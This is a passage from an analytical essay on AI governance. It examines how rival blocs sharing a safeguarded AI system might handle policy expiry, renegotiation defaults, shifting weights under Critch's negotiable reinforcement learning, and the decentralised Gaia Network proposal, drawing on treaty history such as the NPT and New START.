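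Automatic renewal could also undo the benefit of short terms. If developers score this week's policy partly on what next week's achieves, it will learn to act in ways that help its successors, and a thousand weekly policies will behave much like one 20-year policy. When someone suggested pausing and then deciding whether to continue, davidad agreed that it could work, but only if nothing the later agent learns feeds back into the training of the earlier one. The blocs would have to check each other's training code for such feedback.

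### How expiry moves the hold-up

A can keep the old cap by doing nothing unless the policy has an expiry date. If it does, A and B both have to sign something, and either can threaten to let the policy lapse.

Suppose the evidence for a lower cap is public when the term ends, and a lapse would cost each bloc 25. If B pays A an amount t, A ends at t − 5 and B at 20 − t. Nash's rule now measures each bloc's gain relative to a lapse, so it maximises (t + 20) × (45 − t). The payment is again 12.5, and each bloc still ends at +7.5.

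If A would lose 40 from a lapse and B only 10, the rule maximises (t + 35) × (30 − t), which gives a payment of −2.5. B can now withhold agreement to get better terms, so A pays B 2.5 to accept a revision that already hurts A. A ends at −7.5 and B at +22.5. In general, each extra unit A would lose from a lapse moves half a unit from A to B.

Most of that shift would happen without the new evidence. The blocs would want to renew the old cap, and A would have to pay B 15 to sign. Compared with that renewal, the evidence improves each bloc's position by 7.5, however much they would lose from a lapse. This is less than the 10 B would have to spend looking for the evidence, so B still won't look, and an expiry date doesn't fix the incentive to do research.

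### What happens if nobody signs

The blocs have to specify what happens when a policy expires. If a policy that runs a grid expires, both countries lose a service. The end of a policy that approves training runs could leave either nobody or everybody allowed to train. For anything dangerous, permissions should expire but restrictions should stay in place.

A full shutdown puts the most pressure on both sides to agree, but it is costly if they fail. If talks have a 20% chance of failing and a lapse costs 50 in total, each expiry adds an expected loss of 10. This raises the cost of renegotiating from 20 to 30 and the best term from four years to about five. A shutdown may not be a credible threat for systems that people depend on, such as a power grid.

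Automatically extending the old policy avoids that danger, but then the expiry date changes very little, because whichever bloc prefers the old model can wait for the extension.

If the lower cap takes effect as the backup policy, A gets no payment, just as after an alarm, so it has a reason to hide the evidence.

Another possible default comes from *A list of core AI safety problems*, where davidad suggests Nash's rule with a "random dictator" as the disagreement point. If the parties can't agree, a random draw picks one of them to decide. Suppose the draw is fair and the winner may choose only the old cap or the lower one. A would choose the old cap and B the lower one, so before the draw A expects −2.5 and B expects +10. Under Nash's rule, B's payment to A is the t that maximises (t − 2.5) × (10 − t), which is 6.25.

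The table compares these defaults once the evidence is public. The last two columns compare each bloc's result with what it would get by renewing the old cap without the evidence.

| If nobody signs | A ends at | B ends at | Would B spend 10 to find the evidence? | Would A report it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown, costing each bloc 25 | +7.5 | +7.5 | No | Yes |
| Shutdown, costing A 40 and B 10 | −7.5 | +22.5 | No | Yes |
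| Automatic extension of the old cap | +7.5 | +7.5 | No | Yes |
| Backup policy with the lower cap | −5 | +20 | Yes | No |
| Fair draw between the two caps | +1.25 | +13.75 | Yes | Yes |

Only the draw gets B to search and A to report. The evidence changes what B would choose if it won, so it is more valuable to B. The payment of 6.25 also falls between 5 and 10, the range that worked earlier, but here the blocs don't have to know the figures when they sign.

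Governments would probably hate to settle a security question by random draw, even if the draw served mainly as a threat. One commenter objected that a random dictator gives too much power to anyone willing to hurt the others, because the others will concede a great deal to avoid the draw. In the compute-cap case, A might threaten to abolish the cap if it won, so the winner should have only two options.

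A more conventional design would extend the old policy for perhaps 90 days while talks continue, then switch to a backup policy that leaves both blocs somewhat worse off. The extension gives honest negotiators more time, and neither side gains by stalling until it ends.

### How long states make their treaties

Governments have long chosen limited terms for their agreements. In 2001, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos modelled this choice as a problem of learning. States sign an agreement without knowing how it will divide the benefits, find out by living under it, and can then renegotiate. In her model, a limited term is more attractive when states are more uncertain about the division, but less attractive when outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because states then learn little from them.

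In 2005 Koremenos tested a similar theory on a random sample of agreements about economics, the environment, human rights and security. As she predicted, states used limited terms more when they faced more uncertainty and were more risk-averse, and less when renegotiation was more burdensome. She later built a larger sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series. She studied what states choose, so her results don't show that the chosen terms work well. But two of the factors in her results, uncertainty and the burden of renegotiating, roughly correspond to r and K in the formula.

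The formula leaves out her point about noise, which matters a lot for a compute cap. If the true chance of a dangerous result is 5% per run, the earlier test needs more than 70 runs on average to show that the 1% limit is wrong, which takes over three years at 22 runs a year. With a one-year term, the blocs would usually renegotiate before the test gave a result, and each would argue from its own guesses.

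Koremenos also studied the coffee trade. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 ran for five years and set export quotas, which members renegotiated in later agreements as their bargaining power changed. This worked for decades, with interruptions, until members failed to agree on new quotas in July 1989 and suspended the system. Coffee prices fell by about half within months. Exporting countries took most of the loss from this lapse, while importers got cheaper coffee.

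### The Non-Proliferation Treaty becomes permanent

Koremenos's main case in 2001 was the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely. Industrial countries without nuclear weapons, including Italy and West Germany, did not know how its inspections would affect their civilian nuclear industries and wanted a way to reconsider. The compromise was an initial term of 25 years with a review every five years. After that, a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The text did not list expiry as an option.

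By the conference in May 1995, members had 25 years of experience with the inspections, and most wanted to keep the treaty. Indonesia and some other non-aligned countries favoured extending it for repeated fixed periods, which would have let them keep pressing the nuclear powers to disarm. But Canada gathered more than 100 sponsors for an indefinite extension, so everyone knew it would win a vote. The conference extended the treaty indefinitely without voting. It also adopted a stronger review process, a list of disarmament goals and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons.

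Several of those promises remain unfulfilled. The test ban treaty on the list opened for signature in 1996 but has never taken effect. The Middle East zone doesn't exist, and a dispute about it was the main reason the 2015 review ended without an agreed document. The countries that gave up the expiry date had no later deadline they could use to enforce the promises they received in return.

A coalition may also be tempted to make its policies permanent after a few smooth renewals. Permanence made some sense for the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the uncertainty about inspections had mostly gone. Uncertainty about a model of advanced AI will probably last as long as AI keeps changing, so the blocs should be reluctant to trade away the expiry date. They could still copy the treaty's clause that ruled out an outright lapse.

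### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. It took effect in February 2011 with a term of ten years, which the two countries could extend by up to five years.

In 2020 the first Trump administration used New START's approaching expiration to press for a freeze on all warheads and for arms control talks that included China. The United States and Russia did not reach a deal. After President Biden took office, they agreed to the full five-year extension, which took effect two days before the treaty would have expired.

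The treaty provided for only one extension, so the next deadline was harder. By then much of the agreement had stopped working. The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would respect the numerical limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe those limits for another year if the United States did too. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no treaty to replace it.

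When New START expired, its limits ended but the weapons remained. If the compute cap worked the same way, every data centre could run training of any size from the day the agreement ended. The two governments did not agree on a successor in the 15 years after the treaty took effect, because they had stopped trusting each other for reasons that had little to do with warhead counts. An expiry date gives parties an occasion to negotiate, which helps only if they still want an agreement.

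### What expiry leaves behind

A policy's effects remain after it stops. Over a four-year term with 22 runs a year, the blocs would train 88 systems. If the true chance of a dangerous result is 5% per run, about four would be dangerous, and they would still exist after the blocs lowered the cap. The blocs can delete the copies they know about, but larger projects are harder to reverse. In davidad's original post, the policy would spend an initial period building planetary-scale infrastructure, which would outlast any deadline.

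A time-bounded policy also has no incentive to leave things in good order. The timer works because outcomes after the deadline don't count, so a grid controller with a four-year term isn't rewarded for maintaining a power line that would fail in the fifth year. The specification therefore needs a condition on the final state. For example, it could require the certificate to prove a 99% chance that each country's operators can run their own grid for a year after the term ends. To support such a proof, the world model has to cover a longer period than the policy's term.

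The policy may also affect the people who decide on its successor. A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* expected a time limit to make a plan less likely to change people's values as a side effect, but thought some change was inevitable. Such changes would carry over into the next specification.

Dependence on the policy is a more ordinary version of this. After four years of automated control, the engineers who used to run A's grid may have retired or forgotten how. At the start, each country would have lost 25 if the policy lapsed. If B kept its engineers in practice, A might now lose 40 and B only 10, and A would get worse terms at the next renewal as a result. Each country could prevent this by having human operators take over for a day every few months. These drills would also give both sides a realistic idea of how much they would lose from a lapse before they bargained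 over one.

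## Planning with separate or continuously updated models

Every procedure described so far ends with the blocs agreeing on one model. Instead, each bloc could keep its own model and bargain only over what the shared AI system does, or the blocs could link many local models that update as data arrive. In either case, new evidence takes effect without a vote.

### Separate models and one policy

davidad allowed for the first arrangement. In a governance note that Kolly and Segerie published, he wrote that the architecture would collect "even differing world-models" from the parties, then apply a bargaining solution to the candidate policies.

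Parties who disagree about the facts can still agree on a policy, because each judges it by its own beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split. Neither cares about the colour itself, but the policy works as a bet on it that each expects to win.

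A robot that gives Alice's and Bob's interests fixed weights can't follow this policy. With equal weights it always splits the cake, and with more than two-thirds of the weight on Alice it always gives her everything. A well-known theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the weights should be fixed, but it assumes that everyone has the same beliefs.

Critch proved a more general rule, which Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, restated for contracts, treaties and shared AI systems. Take a policy that no party can improve on, by its own beliefs, without making another party worse off by that party's beliefs. At every step, such a policy chooses the action with the largest value of

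w_A × P_A × (value to A) + w_B × P_B × (value to B).

Here w_A and w_B are the starting weights, and P_A and P_B are the probabilities that A's and B's models assigned to everything the system has observed so far. The action's value to each party is also calculated from that party's own model.

The proof takes three steps:

1. The parties can choose between policies by lottery, so the pairs of expected values they can reach form a shape without dents. For every policy on the outer edge of this shape, there are weights under which it has the highest weighted sum.
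2. The weights can stand for the odds of an imaginary coin toss. If the coin lands on A, the world follows A's model and only A's interests count. If it lands on B, the same goes for B. The weighted sum is then the average score of a single agent that doesn't know how the coin landed.
3. A single agent does best by learning from what it sees. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin landed on A is proportional to w_A × P_A, so A's weight has to change in the same way.

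Suppose the parties start with equal weights, and A's model gives the first observation a probability of 0.8 while B's gives it 0.2. The weights become 0.8 and 0.2. If the models again give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the second observation, the weights are then in the ratio 0.64 to 0.04, or about 0.94 to 0.06.

### Shifting weights in the compute-cap case

Suppose A's model puts the chance of a dangerous result at 1% per training run and B's model puts it at 5%. As with the earlier monitor's evidence, each dangerous result multiplies B's weight relative to A's by 5, and each clean run multiplies it by about 0.96. With equal starting weights, 20 runs would lead to these results:

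| Dangerous results in 20 runs | A's weight | B's weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The weights change after every run, whereas the monitor acts only once the evidence reaches 20. If bloc A's model is right, the chance that bad luck ever increases bloc B's relative weight twentyfold is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality. B has the same protection if its own model is right.

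Suppose a lower cap means a gain of 20 for B by B's model and a loss of 30 for A by A's model. (A's loss is larger than the usual 5 because under A's model there is no danger for the lower cap to prevent.) The system lowers the cap when B's weight is above 60%, so one dangerous result in 20 runs is enough. A thinks there is an 18% chance of that even if its model is right, so it would probably insist on a larger starting weight. If A starts with 90%, the system keeps the old cap after two dangerous results in 20 runs and lowers it after three.

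The blocs therefore still have to bargain, but only once, over the starting weights. The theorem doesn't determine these weights. Critch points out that a policy serving only one party also passes the test, and that the weights have to leave each party better off than it would be without a deal. The bargaining solver could calculate them using each bloc's own estimate of its disagreement point.

After the blocs sign, neither can hold up a revision, because revisions don't need anyone's consent. B also doesn't pay A for the lower cap, so B has good reason to look for evidence and A has good reason to hide it, as when the coalition imposes revisions without compensation. If A conceals two of three dangerous results, B's weight after 20 runs is 70% instead of 98%. The blocs may also dispute many more test records, because every record now affects who controls the system.

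A model that loses influence may also be unable to regain it. If both models make the same predictions about runs under the lower cap, those runs don't change the weights, and the lower cap stays. A policy that plans ahead would allow for this, perhaps by waiting for a few more runs before lowering the cap.

### Would the parties report their real beliefs?

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) presented the theorem at a machine-learning conference in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. In the paper's published reviews, one reviewer argued that the rule eliminates cheating, because a party gains influence by submitting a model that predicts well.

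This is not generally true, as the cake example shows. Suppose Bob honestly says 90% green, but Alice, who is really 90% sure of red, claims to be only 50% sure. With equal starting weights, she still gets the whole cake if it looks red, since 0.5 × 30 is more than (0.5 + 0.1) × 20. If it looks green, the robot splits the cake, because her claimed 50% leaves her with enough weight. Under her real beliefs, she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, more than the 27 she would expect if she were honest. Bob expects only 18 and would have done better with an even split. Alice can do this because she has more weight on red than she needs and knows what Bob will report.

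Critch listed honest reporting among the unsolved problems. A party may also exaggerate how well it could do without a deal to get a larger starting weight.

The theorem also assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees. But if A has run far more large training jobs than B, A's confidence is evidence, and B should want to see A's records before settling on a model. Critch suggests that one party might give up some control over the system in exchange for such information. For example, B could offer A a larger starting weight in return for its test records. This might get A to share some evidence before signing, but it wouldn't help with evidence that A finds later.

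Another reviewer doubted that parties could state their beliefs precisely enough. This is a serious obstacle for a coalition that uses credal sets, because the theorem requires a single probability from each party. If the probability of a dangerous result is 0.5–1% in A's model and 3–5% in B's, one such result could multiply B's weight relative to A's by anything from 3 to 10. The blocs would need another rule to choose a number in that range.

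### The losing party

Desai and colleagues tested the rule on a small simulated grid representing a frozen lake. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move succeeds. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that the ice is slippery and that one move in five goes the wrong way as a result.

When every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. After eight moves, it turned and went to goal 1. Each success had multiplied the first party's relative weight by 1/0.8, or 1.25, so eight successes had increased it about sixfold. In a second run on slippery ice, the agent's first move failed. The first party had given this a probability of zero, so it lost all its influence at once and for good.

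A party that expects little from the system may be tempted to end the cooperation, so the experimenters then estimated what the losing party would expect at each point by simulating 100 continuations according to that party's own model. In the first run, the second party thought it had a good chance until the agent turned, after which its expectations fell sharply. The experiment shows when a party would be tempted to leave, but no party could actually do so. It was also very small, and the agent could always see its own position, which makes the problem easier than most that a coalition would face.

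The losing party may not think it was wrong. Under its own model, eight successes in a row had a 17% chance, so it could attribute the result to bad luck. A government could also easily argue that the data were unreliable or the test unfair. Critch and Russell note that contracts built around such bets could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties still uphold the contracts after the bets are settled. In the compute-cap case, it is far from certain that they would, because the bloc that loses influence still owns its data centres.

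A party can limit its losses by admitting uncertainty. Suppose A gives an 80% chance that the true rate is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 5%, while B gives the same two rates 20% and 80%. If the rate turns out to be 5%, A's share of the weight settles near 20% and stays there however many runs follow. By then both blocs believe in the 5% rate, so no disagreement remains to justify A's smaller share. A might therefore resent this even more than losing to a rival it still disagreed with.

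The blocs could also agree on a minimum weight for each party, high enough to make staying worthwhile. This makes the deal less attractive beforehand, since both expect to win, but they might still accept it. A second reviewer thought that people often prefer a fair arrangement to one that looks better for everyone in advance but may turn out lopsided.

### Safety limits when the models differ

Shifting weights are a poor way to make safety decisions. If B's weight falls to 0.06, the system almost ignores B's interests, including its interest in avoiding a catastrophe that A's model rules out. The blocs could instead require a certificate under each bloc's model and use the weights only to choose among policies that pass both checks. But the more pessimistic model would then set the limit on risk, as it does when one credal set covers both views, even if A's model predicts better.

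Separate models do make missing concepts easier to handle. The theorem requires the parties to agree on the system's possible actions and observations, but their models can describe the hidden state of the world in entirely different terms. If A discovers a new mechanism, it can add it to its own model and rewrite its specification without asking B. To keep this fair, the new model should be scored only on predictions made after the change. Otherwise A could fit the model to past observations and get credit for predicting them. The blocs would still need to agree on what counts as a dangerous result, because that is an observation.

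### A network of local models

*Gaia Network* (Kaufmann and Leventov, 2023) proposed a more decentralised way to reach the goals of davidad's architecture. Anyone could publish a probabilistic model of something they know well, such as one farm, or farms in general. Several models of the same thing could compete, and users would choose whichever predicts best for them.

A follow-up, *Gaia Network: An Illustrated Primer* (2024), explains the updates using a plant scientist who has tested a new strain of maize:

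1. She labels the quantities in her model with names from a shared dictionary, for example the percentage gain in maize yield from gene editing.
2. The network sends back a pooled estimate for each quantity, which is a kind of weighted average of what other studies found. Her model uses it as a starting point.
3. Her model combines this estimate with her own field data.
4. She publishes the new estimate but not the data. The network adds it to a permanent record, and other connected models take it into account, including larger ones such as a forecast of the global food supply.

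Suppose the pooled estimate is a 10% gain, give or take 4 points, and her own trials suggest 16% with the same uncertainty. Combining the two gives her a new estimate of 13%, give or take about 2.8 points. The network has to record that this figure already includes the pooled estimate, or it will count the same evidence twice.

A model earns credit by making another model more accurate or less uncertain. This credit is measured as a reduction in free energy, which is roughly the mismatch between a model's conclusions and the available information. The model that receives the contribution calculates the credit. Funders could use these scores to award prizes or decide which research to support, and under the proposal the scores could also be the basis of a market for knowledge.

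Each participant also decides how much weight to give each study in the pool. It might rely on the credit others have given the study, the publisher's reputation, or an independent check of the data. Two participants can therefore get different pooled estimates from the same published studies. According to the primer, participants should converge as they learn which ways of judging quality work. In an architecture draft, Kaufmann and his team add cryptographic signatures so that others can check a participant's claims through random audits or, where feasible, proofs that don't reveal the data.

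### The case against one big model

Kaufmann and Leventov think a single formal model would take too long and require too much of its builders. In their plan, farmers, companies and scientists would build the network because it helps them make their own decisions, and AI safety would benefit as a side effect. They doubt that a scientific collaboration like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, could grow a thousandfold without breaking down. They also find it unclear who would train and control all the task policies in davidad's plan, and whether the plan implies a planned economy.

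Their best argument is that davidad's design puts model-building far from action. A local model that guides one farm is tested every season, so its errors show up quickly. They add that formal guarantees can create false certainty when the underlying model is too simple.

Quick feedback helps with crop yields much more than with catastrophes, because dangerous training runs are rare and the blocs can't safely learn about the worst kind by trial and error. The incentives also differ, since a farmer gets a better forecast by joining, while A may lose the old cap in the compute-cap case by publishing what it knows.

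Kaufmann and Leventov also argue that the network would filter out false information. If participants can ignore bad models, the network's knowledge will improve, and as it improves, participants can spot bad models more easily. Nothing erases earlier knowledge, so participants can return to an old state and reweight what came later. Kaufmann and Leventov call this argument heuristic, and it seems plausible once most contributions are honest. But because good filtering and good knowledge depend on each other, the argument doesn't show that the process would start well, or that it would survive a government whose AI can publish thousands of convincing false models.

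The evidence so far comes from farming. In the first half of 2023, Kaufmann's company, Digital Gaia, built a land-use demonstration with a prototype called Fangorn. Each node models one piece of land, combines satellite data with reports from the people who work there, forecasts the land's condition, and shares its estimates with other nodes. GPT-4 helped turn scientific papers and field reports into model code. The company worked with conservation projects in Colombia but said it lacked the funding to turn Fangorn into a product. The demonstration shows that people can connect local models in a cooperative setting, but it doesn't test what happens when participants gain by misleading each other.

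### Certificates for a moving model

A certificate covers a fixed model, whereas Gaia's estimates can change whenever somebody publishes. The primer proposes that before an AI system acts, decision software query the network and estimate the probability of each outcome. These estimates would include the models' uncertainty, but they would be approximate probabilities rather than proofs. Kaufmann and Leventov say that the network could eventually become as formal as davidad's design if the mathematics is developed and there is enough political support.

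Until then, the blocs could prove a policy safe over a fixed range and keep using it while the live estimate stays within that range. The grid's range for a cold snap is 5–15%, so the policy stays in use if the pooled estimate moves from 9% to 14%, but the backup policy takes over at 16%.

But if A's node gives 14% and B's gives 16%, the blocs disagree about whether the certificate still applies. Each can defend its figure by citing how it weights the studies, so they need an agreed weighting method, which brings part of a single joint model back into the design. An average can also hide the danger. If half the studies estimate 5% and half estimate 25%, the pooled figure is 15%, which is inside the range although none of the studies supports it.

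### Comparing the three designs

| | Single versioned model | Separate models, shifting weights | Gaia Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety proofs | One proof for each version | A proof under every party's model, or the loser's safety concerns may count for little | Only for a frozen copy or a fixed range |
| Hold-up | A party can block a revision if its consent is needed | Nobody can block a shift, but the loser can quit | Nobody can block an update, but a party can withhold data or reject the joint decision |
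| Joining | A newcomer has to accept or renegotiate the whole model | A newcomer needs its own model and a starting weight | A newcomer can connect one local model |

Gaia is the easiest to join. Kaufmann argues that the first farmers would benefit on their first day, because the network could start with estimates from published research, and that each new member would make it more useful to the others. Separate models suit a small group better, because every newcomer's starting weight reduces everyone else's share. A poor country may also lose influence because it can't afford good modellers. It could adopt B's model, but its weight would then rise and fall with B's.

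Automatic updates prevent hold-up only if the blocs also automate the decision that follows. Both blocs might learn from Gaia that training has become more dangerous, but they would still need to choose one cap. If that choice requires A's consent, A can demand its 12.5 as before.

A coalition could use Gaia to collect evidence while keeping a frozen model for its certificates. The monitor would use the live estimates, and at fixed intervals the blocs would decide whether to adopt them as a new version. Each decision would reopen the bargain, but scientists could keep improving the local models between decisions without anyone's permission.
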